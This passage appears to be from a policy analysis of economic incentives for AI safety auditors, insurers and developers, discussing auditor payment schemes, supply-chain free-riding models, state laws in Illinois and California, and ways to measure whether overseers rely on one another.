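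Bova et al. recommend that governments always pay auditors unless there is evidence that they missed something they should have found. With the same numbers, a careful auditor whose clients are all safe would net 3 per client. A careless auditor whose clients are all unsafe would net 4 per client if the government did not find out and nothing if it did. The careful auditor does better only if the government catches the careless one more than a quarter of the time, so the scheme depends on a government that can check the auditors' work.

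A flat payment to every auditor has no effect on quality in this model. A fee that doesn't depend on the findings, as in Illinois and California, likewise gives an auditor no direct reason to be thorough, though Illinois also requires auditors to demonstrate competence. California's rules come closer to the recommended scheme, because the state must set up procedures for removing verifiers who prove incompetent or misrepresent their findings. Bova et al. use 50 companies in their main analysis and find that incentives for auditors help less when there are only about ten, which is closer to the situation in frontier AI.

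In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), one company builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use. In the simplest version, the first company brings the model's safety to β₀ at a cost of c₀β₀². The second raises it to β₁ at a further cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)², and they share revenue of rβ₁. They can bargain over the shares, but the table assumes an equal split, with r = 2 and c₀ = c₁ = 1.

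| Legal minimum | Safety after the first company | Final safety | First company's gain | Second company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 for the second company | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 for the first, 1.2 for the second | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Each company receives only half the revenue from its own safety work, so without a law both do too little. A legal minimum of 0.8 makes the product less safe, even though the companies would have exceeded it without any law, because the first company can do nothing and rely on the second to reach the minimum. When the law sets high enough minimums for both, safety rises and both companies gain. The free-riding here is between companies in a supply chain rather than between overseers.

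The three state laws put their main duties on frontier developers, so they avoid the problem of regulating only the companies that use another developer's model. That problem may be more relevant to insurers and customers who set standards only for those companies.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one model provider and several competing firms that use its model. The provider first invests in safety, which benefits every firm, and then negotiates a fee with each one. Before competing for customers, each firm can add its own safety training, which benefits only that firm. More training data makes accidents less likely, at a rate based on how AI systems have improved with data in practice.

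Competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider may invest too little because it is paid for only part of the benefit. For example (the example is not Tsoy's), a safety improvement that costs the provider 0.6 and is worth 0.5 to each of two firms is worth making, because the total benefit is 1. But if the provider gets only half of that benefit in later negotiations, it earns 0.5 and loses 0.1.

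Several customers pay one provider for safety that benefits them all, as in common agency. But their fees don't depend on whether the outcome is safe, and the provider has already invested by the time they negotiate. Safety falls short because the provider is in a weak position in those negotiations, not because each customer waits for another to offer a reward.

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety level for either the provider or the firms raises investment, though a strict minimum may drive the provider out of the market. Laufer and colleagues reached a different result, which he attributes partly to their using a simple cost curve and not modelling competition between the firms directly. How well a rule for downstream firms would work therefore depends on details that nobody has measured. Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors, such as bad advice or offensive language, and excludes the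 catastrophic risks that the state laws address.

### How free-riding would show up

Nobody appears to have published data showing whether AI overseers free-ride on one another. The most useful figures would be the hours each overseer spends testing a developer before and after another overseer starts work. Insurers' discounts and the dates when other rewards began would also help, but insurers have little reason to reveal their discounts.

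Illinois's disclosure rules will produce some relevant information from 2028. Each audit report must list the people involved, their methods and the kinds of information they examined. Large developers must also summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. Researchers could compare these documents from year to year, although developers can redact them and the public can't demand the auditors' working papers from the state.

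When the audits start, researchers could check whether insurers and government testers do less. But the audits start for every large developer at once, so there is no obvious comparison group. Developers that pass the revenue threshold later could provide one, but there will probably be only a handful.

An insurer that reads a good audit report has less left to find out and may sensibly test less, so a drop in testing hours wouldn't prove free-riding. Researchers would also need to know whether the overseers together missed more faults than before.

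A developer could measure this more directly by planting known faults in test versions of its system and telling some evaluators, chosen at random, that another team was examining the same version. If those evaluators worked fewer hours and found fewer faults, they would be relying on the other team. Suppose evaluators find a planted fault 80 percent of the time when they think they are alone and 60 percent of the time when they expect a second team. About 80 independent evaluations in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.
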